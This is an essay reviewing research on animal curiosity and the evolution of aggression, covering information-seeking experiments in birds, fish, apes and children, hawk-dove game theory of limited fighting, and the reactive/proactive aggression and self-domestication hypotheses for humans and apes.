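Even if pigeons and starlings are not curious, a habit that can lose them 80% of their food needs an evolutionary explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the habit loses them food only in the laboratory. In the wild, a predator that sees its prey escape can give up the chase and look for something else, so bad news saves it time. A bird that evolved under those conditions might ignore the time after bad news when it chooses between options, even in an experiment that forces it to wait.

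Suppose each wait lasts ten seconds. The uninformative option gives food half the time, so the bird waits an average of 20 seconds per meal. The informative option gives food a tenth of the time, so the average wait is 100 seconds per meal. But if the bird counts only the waits that follow good news, it counts ten seconds per meal, and the informative option looks twice as good as the other. The informative option would look just as good if it gave food even more rarely, as long as it sometimes did.

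On this theory, news that arrives just before the food should not attract the birds, because it would no longer save time. The researchers tested this and found that the strong preference for the poorer option depended on getting the news right after the choice. But an animal that found uncertainty unpleasant would also want it to end early, and monkeys and humans both value early news more than late news, so the experiment doesn't rule out curiosity. It does make the starlings a doubtful example, because a bird that ignores some of its waiting time when comparing the options could show the same preference without wanting information.

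### The indifferent goldfish

If liking good news were enough to produce the preference, any animal that learns to like signals for food should show it. Goldfish can learn to like such signals, so in *Do goldfish like to be informed?* Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave the task to eight of them. Each fish chose by swimming to one side of its tank, then saw a coloured circle for five seconds before a food pellet did or didn't arrive. Each side gave food half the time.

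Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish developed no preference for either side. When only one side was available, they swam to it more slowly if it was the informative one. Their behavior showed that they had learned what the circles meant, since they stayed near the dispenser when food was certain or possible and swam away when none was coming. The researchers conclude that ordinary learning about signals doesn't produce a preference for information in goldfish, and that some birds and mammals may have evolved a special mechanism for seeking it.

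A follow-up test weakens this argument. When the fish could choose between the circles themselves, they avoided the one that signaled no food but showed no preference between the one that signaled certain food and those that signaled a 50% chance. Since good news attracted these fish no more than uncertainty did, the good-news explanation doesn't predict a preference for the informative side either. If bad news put the fish off, the explanation predicts a slight dislike of that side, which fits their slower swimming.

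The goldfish results could mean that the fish lack curiosity, or that their dislike of the bad-news circle cancelled it out. The wait may also have been too short, since other animals show stronger preferences when the wait is longer. A useful next experiment would be to remove the bad-news circle, as the researchers suggest.

### Apes, children and hidden cups

These tasks take many sessions to learn, but there is a simpler test for apes and children. *Comparative curiosity* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2023) gave them a choice between a transparent cup with a visible reward and an opaque cup with unknown contents. The opaque cup always held more, but participants could discover this only by choosing it.

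In the experiment most like the children's, 21 captive chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans could take one visible grape or an opaque cup hiding two grapes. Each ape chose 16 times, and all but five of them took the visible grape every time. The experimenter then twice offered them a different opaque cup and revealed that it contained more food. When the apes went back to the original cups, they chose the opaque one 68% of the time, compared with 16% before. They had evidently generalized from one opaque cup to the other.

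Children aged three and five played the same game for stickers. They had only four choices before the experimenter showed them what was in a different opaque cup, but 40 of the 52 children tried the original opaque cup at least once. On average, they chose the original cup 41% of the time before the demonstration and 56% afterwards. In an earlier version, where the experimenter told the children that the aim was to find stickers, the figures were 52% and 77%.

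Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think that children are more motivated than apes to explore the unknown. They define curiosity as exploration that reduces uncertainty, whatever the motive, so a child who hopes for more stickers counts as curious. If curiosity means wanting information for its own sake, the experiment can't distinguish it from a willingness to gamble. The researchers say that the apes may simply have been more averse to risk. *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task* gives this some support, since apes in that experiment chose a safe reward more often when they hadn't seen where the experimenter hid the alternative.

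The children's choices were also close to random. A child choosing by coin toss would try the opaque cup at least once in four choices 94% of the time, which is more often than these children did. Even after learning what was in an opaque cup, they still chose the transparent one in nearly half of the remaining trials. Perhaps they liked variety or were making up their own rules. The apes' results were clearer, since most of them consistently chose the food they could see.

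Age is another problem, because the apes were about 25 on average and the children were at most five. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* notes that great apes are more curious about objects when they are young. Comparing young apes with young children, or adult apes with adult humans, would show how much of the difference is due to species. The experiment shows only that adult captive apes are more cautious than small children when exploring means passing up a visible reward.

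### Orangutans in forests and zoos

An animal's surroundings can also change how curious it appears. Wild orangutans usually show little interest in unfamiliar objects unless they have seen an experienced companion handle them. *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans* reports that captive orangutans are much more interested in new objects. According to *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, such differences between wild and captive apes are so large that studies of captive apes may have limited value for understanding evolution.

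In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) recorded about 12,000 occasions in ordinary life on which 51 Sumatran orangutans examined and manipulated objects. The zoo animals did this more often than the wild ones and used a wider range of actions, 123 kinds compared with 63. They also did more to each object, even objects that wild orangutans also had. Yet the actions both groups used first appeared at similar ages. Laumer and colleagues conclude that orangutans have more potential for exploration than they show in the wild.

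There are several possible reasons why captive orangutans explore more than wild ones. Wild orangutans spend much of their time in trees, where they need their hands to hold on. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* points out that captive animals have spare time and energy because people feed them. They also don't have to watch for predators. If new things have never hurt an animal, it may also lose its fear of them and show a curiosity that the fear had held back. But a zoo orangutan with nothing else to do may explore out of boredom rather than curiosity.

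Wild orangutans' caution therefore doesn't show that they lack curiosity. Fear is less likely to explain the caution of the apes in the cup experiment, since they were captive and used to choosing between cups. More likely, they did not want to risk losing a grape they could already see.

### Childhood as a time to explore

Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that this long childhood helps solve the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Adults keep a child fed and safe, so she can explore widely while she is young and exploit her knowledge when she grows up. In support of this view, Gopnik and her colleagues found that children consider unlikely hypotheses more readily than adults.

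Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, tested whether toddlers explore more broadly than older children, as they should if exploration declines steadily from infancy. In the study, 105 American children aged 22 months to 12 years each played alone with Toca Kitchen Monsters, a touchscreen game in which players prepare food for a monster and watch its reaction. Players can chop, blend, boil, fry or microwave any of eight foods, then add salt or pepper. One monster, for example, dislikes raw lemons but loves blended ones. The game has no points or set goals, and the researchers gave no instructions beyond demonstrating one touch.

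The researchers analysed the first five minutes of play. To measure how varied it was, they listed, in order, everything a child touched and ran the list through a file-compression program, which shortens repeated patterns. The list would shrink a great deal if a child went from carrot to pan to monster over and over, even though she had used several objects, and less if she kept trying new combinations. The researchers corrected for the number of touches because older children tapped faster.

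The older children played less repetitively and discovered more new objects per touch. Pelz and Kidd conclude that exploration becomes broader and more efficient through childhood, which casts doubt on the idea that it declines steadily from a highly exploratory infancy.

The study included no adults, so it is limited evidence against the idea that childhood is for exploring. Exploration could broaden until the age of 12 and then narrow. Age explained only 14% of the variation in the complexity of the children's play, so many young children explored more elaborately than older ones. The measures also reflect skill as well as motivation. A two-year-old may badly want to know what the monster will eat but forget what she has already tried, and Pelz and Kidd think that improving memory partly explains the change with age. They also left out 21 children who stopped playing before five minutes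 were up, who may have been the least curious.

Laumer and colleagues note that human infants handle and examine objects most often at around two, and after that do so less often but in more varied and complex ways. Similarly, wild orangutans explore most often at two or three, while they still depend on their mothers, but the number of things they do with an object keeps rising with age. So Gopnik could be right that protection encourages exploration, and Pelz and Kidd could also be right that older children explore better.

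None of this shows that childhood became long because exploring was useful, since children might grow slowly for some other reason and use the time to explore. To test Gopnik's evolutionary claim, researchers would need to compare many species and see whether those with longer protected periods explore more when young, after allowing for differences in diet and danger.

### How old curiosity is

Exploration is widespread in animals. Pelz and Kidd cite studies of it in crabs, bees, ants, moths and roundworms. But a roundworm that searches for food may have no interest in information, so these cases don't establish when curiosity evolved.

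The strongest evidence comes from studies of humans and macaques. Both will give up part of a reward for information they can't use, and both look longest at things that are moderately surprising. They probably inherited these tendencies from a common ancestor, since otherwise the tendencies would have had to evolve separately in two closely related lineages. If so, curiosity is much older than humans and evolved without a human-sized brain or a human childhood.

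Whether curiosity goes back to the common ancestor of birds and mammals depends on whether pigeons and starlings want information or only good news. If they want information, curiosity evolved either before the two lineages split or separately in each. If they want only good news, their behaviour resembles a monkey's but has a different cause, so it isn't evidence of when curiosity evolved. The goldfish results can't settle the question, because goldfish are one species among tens of thousands of bony fish, and even a true absence of curiosity might mean that their ancestors had lost it. Results from reptiles would help more, because birds descend from reptiles, but the review lists none.

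Invertebrates may offer the best chance of finding a separate origin of curiosity. Ajuwon and colleagues propose testing the common cuttlefish, which learns quickly and can wait for a better meal. Its ancestors split from ours about 500 million years ago, and its lineage probably evolved intelligence independently. If cuttlefish are curious, curiosity probably evolved at least twice. However, the experimenters would have to offer the cuttlefish bad news as well as good, or the results would be open to the same doubt as those from pigeons.

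## Why animals fight, and why most fights are limited

When two males compete for females or territory, the winner usually leaves more offspring than the loser. Even so, males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Arabian oryx have horns that point so far backwards that two males have to kneel, with their heads between their knees, to aim them at each other. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, called such contests "limited war" and asked how natural selection could produce them, when we might expect it to give males the deadliest possible weapons and the will to use them.

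They also exaggerated when they wrote that mule deer bucks fight "furiously but harmlessly". *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reports that 19% of the 21 mature bucks a researcher observed for one season were wounded. In a Polish population of moose, fights killed about 4% of the bulls each year. At that rate, fights would kill about a third of bulls over ten years of competing.

Clutton-Brock also doubts that branching antlers are poor weapons. A single forward spike might do more damage, but branches catch and grip an opponent's antlers, which protects the stag's own head and neck. So deer are less restrained than they seemed. Even so, many contests between well-armed animals end without injury.

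### Lorenz's theory of building pressure

Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, thought that animals have an inborn aggressive drive. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater, reviewing Lorenz's book *On Aggression*, described it as a "universal primary drive". Lorenz pictured the drive as water building up in a tank until a fight releases it. If he was right, an animal should become more ready to attack the longer it goes without fighting.

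Hunger does build up like this, because cells use up blood sugar and the shortage stimulates parts of the brain. Scott (1968) objected in *That Old-Time Aggression* that a physiologist would want to see a comparable bodily change before accepting that aggression arises spontaneously. The closest equivalent in red deer is testosterone, but its level follows the mating season. As Clutton-Brock told Sridhar, it declines gradually during the rut and then drops sharply when stags leave the females.

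The alternative is that aggression depends on what an animal is likely to gain or lose by fighting. *The logical stag* (Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues, 1979) found that stags fought most often and most intensely where they had most to gain, and tended to avoid rivals they were unlikely to beat. Lorenz could reply that pressure makes a stag ready to fight and the situation only determines whom he fights. But it is hard to see why selection would favour a pressure that often made animals fight over nothing. A drive to explore is useful because an animal can't know beforehand what it will find. An animal can usually see a rival or a female, though, so it can wait until it has a reason to fight.

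Lorenz thought animals limit their aggression so as not to endanger the survival of their species, according to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023). But a snake that did use its fangs might win more females, and its offspring would inherit the habit. Restraint would then disappear, however good it was for the species, unless it also benefited the individuals that showed it.

### A computer test of restraint

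Maynard Smith and Price used a computer simulation to test whether restraint could benefit individuals. Two animals of equal strength took turns choosing whether to use a harmless tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then had to retreat. An animal scored 60 for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch, and gained up to 20 for saving time if it escaped serious injury.

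The researchers compared five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics, and retreats if its opponent does.
- Hawk uses dangerous tactics until it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- Bully attacks an opponent that doesn't fight back, and retreats from one that keeps attacking.
- Retaliator uses harmless tactics unless its opponent makes a dangerous move, and then replies in kind.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't respond.

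They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each row of the table shows the five strategies' average scores against the opponent named on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
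| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every contest is against a Hawk. Hawks lose 19.5 points in such a contest and Mice gain 19.5, so Mice would spread. Hawks and Bullies score 80 against Mice, so either would spread in a population of Mice. But in a population of Retaliators, no other strategy scores more than the Retaliators' own 29. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once most of the population follows it.

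However, Retaliator isn't quite stable by the formal definition later in the same paper. Mice also score 29 among Retaliators, and the two strategies do equally well against Mice, so the number of Mice could grow by chance. Once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators because they can exploit the Mice. Leimar and McNamara add that other researchers soon questioned the numbers. Still, both leading strategies fight with restraint, and Hawk does badly against either.

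Hawks do badly because opponents that hit back injure them. A male that retreats unhurt loses little if he will have other chances to mate. Hawk would be the best strategy if a male had only one fight in his life and his only chance to breed depended on it. It would also be the best strategy if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, because the animal that struck first would usually win.

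These scores measure how well each individual does, not how well the species does. Wrestling instead of biting may help the species, but on this account snakes wrestle because those that bit their rivals tended to get bitten.

### The hawk–dove game

A simpler model, the hawk–dove game, makes it possible to calculate how much fighting to expect. Two animals meet over a prize worth V, measured in its effect on their reproduction. A hawk fights for the prize, while a dove displays but runs away if the other animal attacks. Two doves share the prize. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. The average payoffs, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives them, are:

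| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a proportion p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. The hawk's advantage is the difference between them:

(V − pC)/2

Hawks do better than doves when p is below V/C and worse when p is above it. If V is less than C, the population therefore settles where p = V/C. This can mean that some animals always play hawk, or that every animal plays hawk some of the time.

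If V = 2 and C = 10, the stable share of hawks is 20%. A dove meets another dove 80% of the time and gets 1, so it averages 0.8. A hawk meets another hawk 20% of the time and loses 4 on average, and it gains 2 in the rest of its meetings, so it also averages 0.8. Only 4% of all meetings are between two hawks, so 96% end without a fight.

A population of doves alone would have an average payoff of 1, so everyone would be better off without hawks. But a lone hawk among them would earn 2, and its descendants would spread until they made up a fifth of the population. Selection limits the fighting here but doesn't produce the best outcome for the group.

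Fights become rarer as C, the harm from injury, increases. If C were 100, hawks would make up 2% of the population, and only one meeting in 2,500 would end in a fight. In the simulation, by contrast, very dangerous tactics favoured Hawk. The results differ because neither animal in the hawk–dove game can disable its opponent before its opponent can respond.

When V exceeds C, hawks do better than doves however common hawks are, so doves disappear. The animals then fight at every meeting because the prize is worth the risk. With V = 12 and C = 10, they average 1 per meeting, while a population of doves would average 6.

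In the game, doves share the prize and lose nothing, which is too optimistic. If two animals can't hurt each other and neither will share, the one that persists longer wins. Maynard Smith and Price showed that no fixed amount of persistence is stable, since an animal that held out slightly longer would beat everyone else. In the stable population, the amount of fitness x that an animal will give up before it quits varies randomly, with probability density (1/V)e^(−x/V) for a prize worth V. Each animal then wins half the time and loses V/2 on average, so its expected gain is zero, and the two animals' harmless displays together waste as much fitness, on average, as the prize is worth.

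### Judging strength

Real rivals are rarely equal. In a version of the game in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, the stronger animal is more likely to win. If an animal has a probability w of beating an opponent that is certain to fight, fighting is worth wV − (1 − w)C on average and retreating is worth nothing. It should therefore fight only if

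w > C/(V + C)

Suppose the winner of a fight gains V and the loser loses C. With V = 2 and C = 10, an animal needs a better than 83% chance of winning to gain from fighting on average. Two opponents can't both have that chance, so if both know their relative strength, at least one should back down. If V rises to 12, the threshold falls to about 45%, and evenly matched animals should both fight.

Because fighting can injure them, animals have a reason to learn about a rival's strength first. Red deer stags seem to do this by roaring. During the rut, they roar several times a minute, day and night. Clutton-Brock thinks weak stags can't bluff, because a stag that is exhausted or in poor condition can't keep this up. He and Steve Albon played recorded roars to stags and concluded that roaring lets stags assess each other.

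Displays also predict the outcome of contests between male lizards. *Male scent-marks predict fitness via socio-spatial dominance, but not female choice* analysed 544 contests and found that a male's odds of winning were 18 times as high when he raised his body. That doesn't prove that the display made the rival back down, because a male may raise his body when he is already winning.

If assessment works, most dangerous fights should be between well-matched rivals, but even well-matched rivals often fight mildly. *Allometry and Fighting Behaviour of a Dimorphic Stag Beetle Cyclommatus mniszechi* describes 55 staged contests between males of similar size. Only 14 escalated to the most aggressive struggles, and the researchers saw no injuries.

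It is less clear that animals compare themselves with their opponents. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* combined results from 36 species. In species where contests do serious harm, stronger losers held out for longer, but the winner's strength made no difference to how long the contest lasted. If losers were comparing themselves with winners, they should have given up sooner against stronger ones. Many losers may instead stop when they reach their own limit.

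### Respect for ownership

Animals can also settle a dispute by a convention, such as "fight if you were here first, and leave if you weren't". Suppose everyone follows this rule in the hawk–dove game with V = 2 and C = 10, and each animal is the owner half the time. Owners get 2 and intruders get 0 without a fight, so everyone averages 1. A lone hawk gains 2 as an owner but loses 4 on average as an intruder, so it averages −1. A lone dove averages 0.5, because it shares the prize when it is the owner. The rule is therefore stable, and everyone averages as much as in a population of doves.

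An early field test seemed to confirm that animals do this. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to settle there and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time. However, Leimar and McNamara report that in later observations, an owner who left for a while usually won his patch back. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory fought longer for it.

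Owners tend to win in many species. In the 544 lizard contests, residents were three times more likely to win than intruders. But the calculation would work just as well if intruders always won, so it can't explain why owners tend to win. Leimar and McNamara think owners are usually either better fighters or more motivated because they know what the territory is worth.

### What is worth defending

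An animal also has to be able to keep what it wins. If food is very sparse, it needs a territory too large to patrol. If there is enough food for everyone, chasing others away wastes energy. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* therefore predicts that defence will usually be most common when food is moderately abundant and moderately clumped.

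In 1975 Frank Gill and Larry Wolf studied whether golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya save energy by defending flowers. *The Cheapest Way To Go* (Birds Outside My Window, 2013) explains that undefended flowers hold little nectar because so many birds visit them. A sunbird feeding there burns 4 kilojoules an hour and needs eight hours to get enough food, for a total of 32 kilojoules. Chasing rivals takes energy too, but Gill and Wolf found that a sunbird used less energy in a day if it defended a rich patch, where it could feed faster.

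Migrating rufous hummingbirds in Arizona seem to defend as much ground as they need to secure a supply of nectar. According to *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality* (1978), the largest territories covered 100 times the area of the smallest but held only five times as many flowers.

A territory is harder to defend when there are more competitors. *The Effect of Intruder Density on Territoriality and Dominance* found in an experiment that resident swimming crabs held smaller territories as the number of intruders rose. With seven intruders, being the resident may no longer have been an advantage.

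### When animals fight to the death

Some animals fight to the death. The roundworm *Steinernema longicaudum* breeds inside dead insects, and one insect can support up to 300,000 worms. Only a few males arrive at first, so a male that kills the others can mate with all the females. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that when researchers paired males of the type that invades insects, one killed the other in more than half of the pairs. Males of the type that develops inside the insect rarely killed each other. They normally have many more rivals, so killing one gains them little.

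Honeybee queens also kill each other when several emerge in the same colony, since at most one can inherit it. A queen that retreated would have no other chance to reproduce, so she has nothing to lose by fighting. Her sting is adapted for killing, unlike the horns and antlers that many longer-lived animals use in pushing contests.

Leimar and McNamara argue from such cases that Maynard Smith and Price overrated retaliation. The danger of a contest depends mainly on how much an animal stands to gain now compared with its future chances of reproducing. Animals that live long and can expect other chances to breed should therefore evolve to fight little, especially if they can judge each other's strength or their food isn't worth defending.

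Animals that rarely fight can still be ready to. In the hawk–dove game, the stable share of hawks is above zero whenever the prize is worth anything. Respect for ownership prevents fights only because owners would fight if they had to. Maynard Smith and Price argue that contests could not remain purely symbolic, because an animal that ignored the threats would win every time. An animal that never fought back could do well only where others had little to gain by taking what it had, or where something else stopped them.

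### Relatives, repeated meetings and learning

These models treat opponents as unrelated strangers who meet once. Relatives share genes, so an animal that injures its brother harms copies of some of its own genes. If each animal in the hawk–dove game counts its opponent's gains and losses at half the value of its own, as selection should favour between full siblings, the stable share of hawks drops from 20% to about 7%. But relatedness doesn't always prevent killing. Honeybee queens kill rival queens, which are often their sisters.

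Animals that live in groups meet the same rivals repeatedly. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) shows that a modified hawk–dove game with repeated meetings can lead to open fighting, peaceful sharing or stable dominance relationships. Neighbours may also watch a fight. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extended the hawk–dove game to include bystanders that adjust their behaviour according to who wins. A win may then be worth more than the immediate prize, because it can make future opponents back down.

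The hawk–dove game also assumes that each animal has a fixed strategy, but many animals learn from their fights. Lizards that had won their last contest were twice as likely to win the next. Some of them were probably better fighters, but in many species, winning itself makes an animal more likely to win again and losing makes it more likely to lose, even against new opponents. Leimar and McNamara describe newer models in which animals learn their place in a hierarchy by something like reinforcement learning. An animal that learned this way could lose a few early fights through bad luck and then submit to rivals it could have beaten.

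## Reactive and proactive aggression in apes and humans

The hawk–dove game does not distinguish between an animal that attacks in a rage and one that has planned its attack. Humans and chimpanzees do both, but people lose their tempers and hit each other far less often than chimpanzees do, and they are at least as good at organising a killing. So a claim that intelligence is associated with aggression, or with peacefulness, has to specify the kind of aggression.

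### Angry attacks and planned ones

Reactive aggression is an angry or fearful response to a threat, frustration or provocation. A typical example is a driver who jumps out of his car to punch someone who cut him off. Proactive aggression is a planned attack made to gain something, such as a mugging. *Maladaptive Aggression* describes reactive aggression as highly emotional, with the body prepared to fight or flee, and proactive aggression as controlled, with little emotion or arousal. According to *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior*, a reactive aggressor only wants to get rid of whatever provoked him, while a proactive one keeps his attention on a particular target. Proactive aggression is rarer in most species.

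Some attacks fit neither description. A man who is insulted on Monday and takes revenge on Friday may be calm when he strikes, but he planned the attack because he was angry. A mugger may lose his temper when his victim laughs at him. The psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson objected to the two categories for similar reasons. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* adds that the same person can show both kinds of aggression, so researchers dispute whether they can sort offenders strictly into one or the other. The distinction is more useful for describing what happens in an attack than for classifying people.

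Experiments on cats provided early evidence that angry and quiet attacks have different causes in the brain. From the 1960s, researchers passed weak electric currents through a cat's hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. When they stimulated the part near the middle, the cat hissed, arched its back and struck out. When they stimulated an area further to the side, it stalked a rat and bit it, with little sign of rage. In *The evolution of human aggression*, published in The Ecologist, the Harvard anthropologist Richard Wrangham explains that nerve connections between the two pathways in cats inhibit one kind of attack while the other is under way.

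The cats' quiet attack was hunting, though, which is not aggression in the narrower sense. A planned murder is also calm and aimed at a target, but a murderer uses memory and foresight as well, so a circuit for biting rats could be only part of the explanation.

Later experiments on mice were more precise. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in one part of the hypothalamus, and male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Silencing these neurons made the mice fight other males less. A later review by Lischinsky and Lin (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2020) describes two parallel circuits. One runs from the hypothalamus to the midbrain and is linked with inborn actions such as biting. The other includes dopamine cells, which are involved in reward, and seems to drive aggressive behaviour acquired over time, such as some kinds of birdsong.

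This division differs from the one between reactive and proactive aggression, because a bird may sing a learned song the moment a rival appears. But the research shows that aggression doesn't come from a single mechanism that varies only in strength.

Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that reactive and proactive aggression use the same brain regions, but that those regions are connected differently for each. He infers that natural selection can change one without the other, and cites breeds of rat that are unusually high in proactive aggression and low in reactive aggression. The rats are better evidence than the wiring, because circuits can differ and still be hard to alter separately. However, rats' planning is presumably much simpler than a person's.

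### How often apes fight, and how often they kill

Wrangham thinks humans have the same combination as those rats. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2017), he argues that humans resemble chimpanzees in their high propensity for proactive aggression but are closer to bonobos in their low propensity for reactive aggression. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to us, and more closely related to each other.

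Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, estimates that aggressive conflict occurs within human groups between a hundredth and a thousandth as often as among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Yet chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers die from attacks between groups at rates of the same order of magnitude. The exact ratio for conflict within groups is doubtful because an early comparison of non-lethal attacks used only two chimpanzee populations and one group of recently settled hunter-gatherers, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the difference to disappear.

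The estimates of killing are less certain. Scientific American's *Quitting the hominid fight club* points out that one estimate for chimpanzees in Uganda, 2,790 deaths per 100,000 a year, was based on 18 killings that researchers witnessed. Across all sites since 1960, researchers had observed 31 killings between groups, and 17 of the victims were infants. They suspected a few dozen more because an animal disappeared or they found a body. Chimpanzees certainly kill their neighbours, but a few extra deaths could change the estimated rate a lot.

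Bonobos have a reputation for peacefulness, which Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, tested by following males of both species. Observers watched 12 bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for 2,047 hours and 14 chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, for 7,309 hours. They recorded the aggression that each male gave and received, including charges and chases. Their counts work out at these rates:

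| Aggressive acts per 100 hours of watching a male | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25.5 | 8.9 |
| With physical contact | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| By him towards another male | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| By another male towards him | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| By him towards a female | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| By a female towards him | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Male bonobos were involved in nearly three times as much aggression as male chimpanzees, although nobody has confirmed a killing by bonobos. Aggression seemed to benefit males of both species. Those that used more physical aggression mated more often with females that showed signs of fertility. Among the bonobos in the study, the two males with the highest rates of physical aggression had fathered 80% of the offspring.

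Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male bonobos fight more because fighting is safer for them. Male chimpanzees had allies in 13% of their aggressive acts, compared with 1% for male bonobos. A chimpanzee that starts a fight may therefore face several opponents, who could kill him. He also needs the other males to help defend the group's territory. In the hawk–dove game, a greater risk of injury makes fights rarer, so the species with the deadlier fights could well have fewer of them. This explanation fits the results, but a comparison of five communities can't rule out others.

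Studies disagree about whether chimpanzees are more aggressive than bonobos. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared 13 groups of bonobos and nine of chimpanzees in European zoos and found no overall difference in aggression, even when they counted only aggression involving physical contact. The groups varied so much that both species were among the few most aggressive and the few least aggressive. Bryon and colleagues cite a study of wild apes in which male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, used more physical aggression than male bonobos at Wamba.

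So the threefold difference between Kokolopori and Gombe probably doesn't hold for the two species as a whole. The zoo study did confirm that female bonobos are aggressive towards males more often than female chimpanzees are, and that male chimpanzees direct a larger share of their aggression at females. It couldn't measure raids or killings between groups, because zoo apes have no neighbours to attack.

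These findings complicate the claim that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive. Brian Hare, who developed this idea with Wrangham and others, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of it "clearly need refinement", but that an important difference remained: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." He is right about that difference, but it may not support the idea that bonobos lost reactive aggression, because the killings are often planned or at least cooperative. If most squabbles within a group are reactive, male bonobos at Kokolopori seem to show plenty of reactive aggression. Neither Mouginot's team nor Bryon's classified attacks as reactive or proactive, and both recommend that future studies do so.

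It is also hard to say whether chimpanzees or bonobos changed. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that bonobos did, because chimpanzees are more like gorillas, especially in skull shape. Michael Wilson, one of Mouginot's co-authors, told the University of Minnesota that the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos was probably very different from all three.

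### Lethal violence across mammals

A 2016 study by José María Gómez and colleagues extends the comparison beyond two apes to about a thousand mammal species. It used records of deaths to estimate how many were caused by members of the same species. National Geographic gives the results as about 0.3% of deaths for mammals in general and 2% for primates. Our place in the family tree suggests that early humans also had a rate of about 2%, and remains from the Palaeolithic (Old Stone Age) roughly match this.

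Rates of lethal violence among humans have since changed too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Violence caused 12% of recorded deaths in the medieval period, compared with 1.33% worldwide over the last century.

Live Science's *Primates, Including Humans, Are the Most Violent Animals* reports Wrangham's doubts about the study. Ancient bones may understate violence, since a stab in the belly can kill without marking the skeleton. The records for different mammals, living and dead, are also hard to compare. His main objection is that humans kill adults exceptionally often. A species whose males kill many infants could have the same overall rate of killing as one whose adults kill each other, though the behaviour is quite different. The 2% figure is a reasonable guess at how much killing our ancestors did, but it doesn't distinguish planned killing from fights that went too far.

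### The self-domestication hypothesis

Wrangham and Hare believe humans became less reactively aggressive through self-domestication, selection against reactive aggression within a species without a human breeder. Their argument begins with domesticated mammals, which tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than their wild relatives, and males and females that look more alike. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. In experiments, selecting animals only for tameness produced some of these traits, so a species with the syndrome may have gone through selection for tameness.

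Humans have several of these traits. Wrangham notes that fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 315,000 years old, already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans. He concludes that selection against reactive aggression began more than 300,000 years ago in our species' lineage, but not in those of other humans such as Neanderthals.

One hypothesis links temperament to anatomy through neural crest cells, which move through the embryo and help form the face, skin pigment and the glands that release adrenaline. If selection for calmness reduced the supply of these cells, it might also shorten the face and leave white patches on the coat. Wrangham cites evidence that modern humans carry genetic variants connected with self-domestication that two extinct human groups, the Neanderthals and Denisovans, lacked.

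The argument is weakest where it infers behaviour from anatomy. Even if selecting for tameness shortens faces, a short face could have evolved for some other reason. Wrangham accepts that our supposed syndrome might be a series of unrelated changes, but replies that no other kind of selection is known to produce the whole set. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that selection for tameness does produce the whole set.

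### The Russian foxes

Most of that evidence comes from silver foxes. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia, and Lyudmila Trut later joined him. They watched how each young fox reacted to people and bred only the tamest. After several generations some foxes wagged their tails and sought human company. Later generations included animals with white patches, floppy ears and curled tails, although the researchers had selected only for behaviour.

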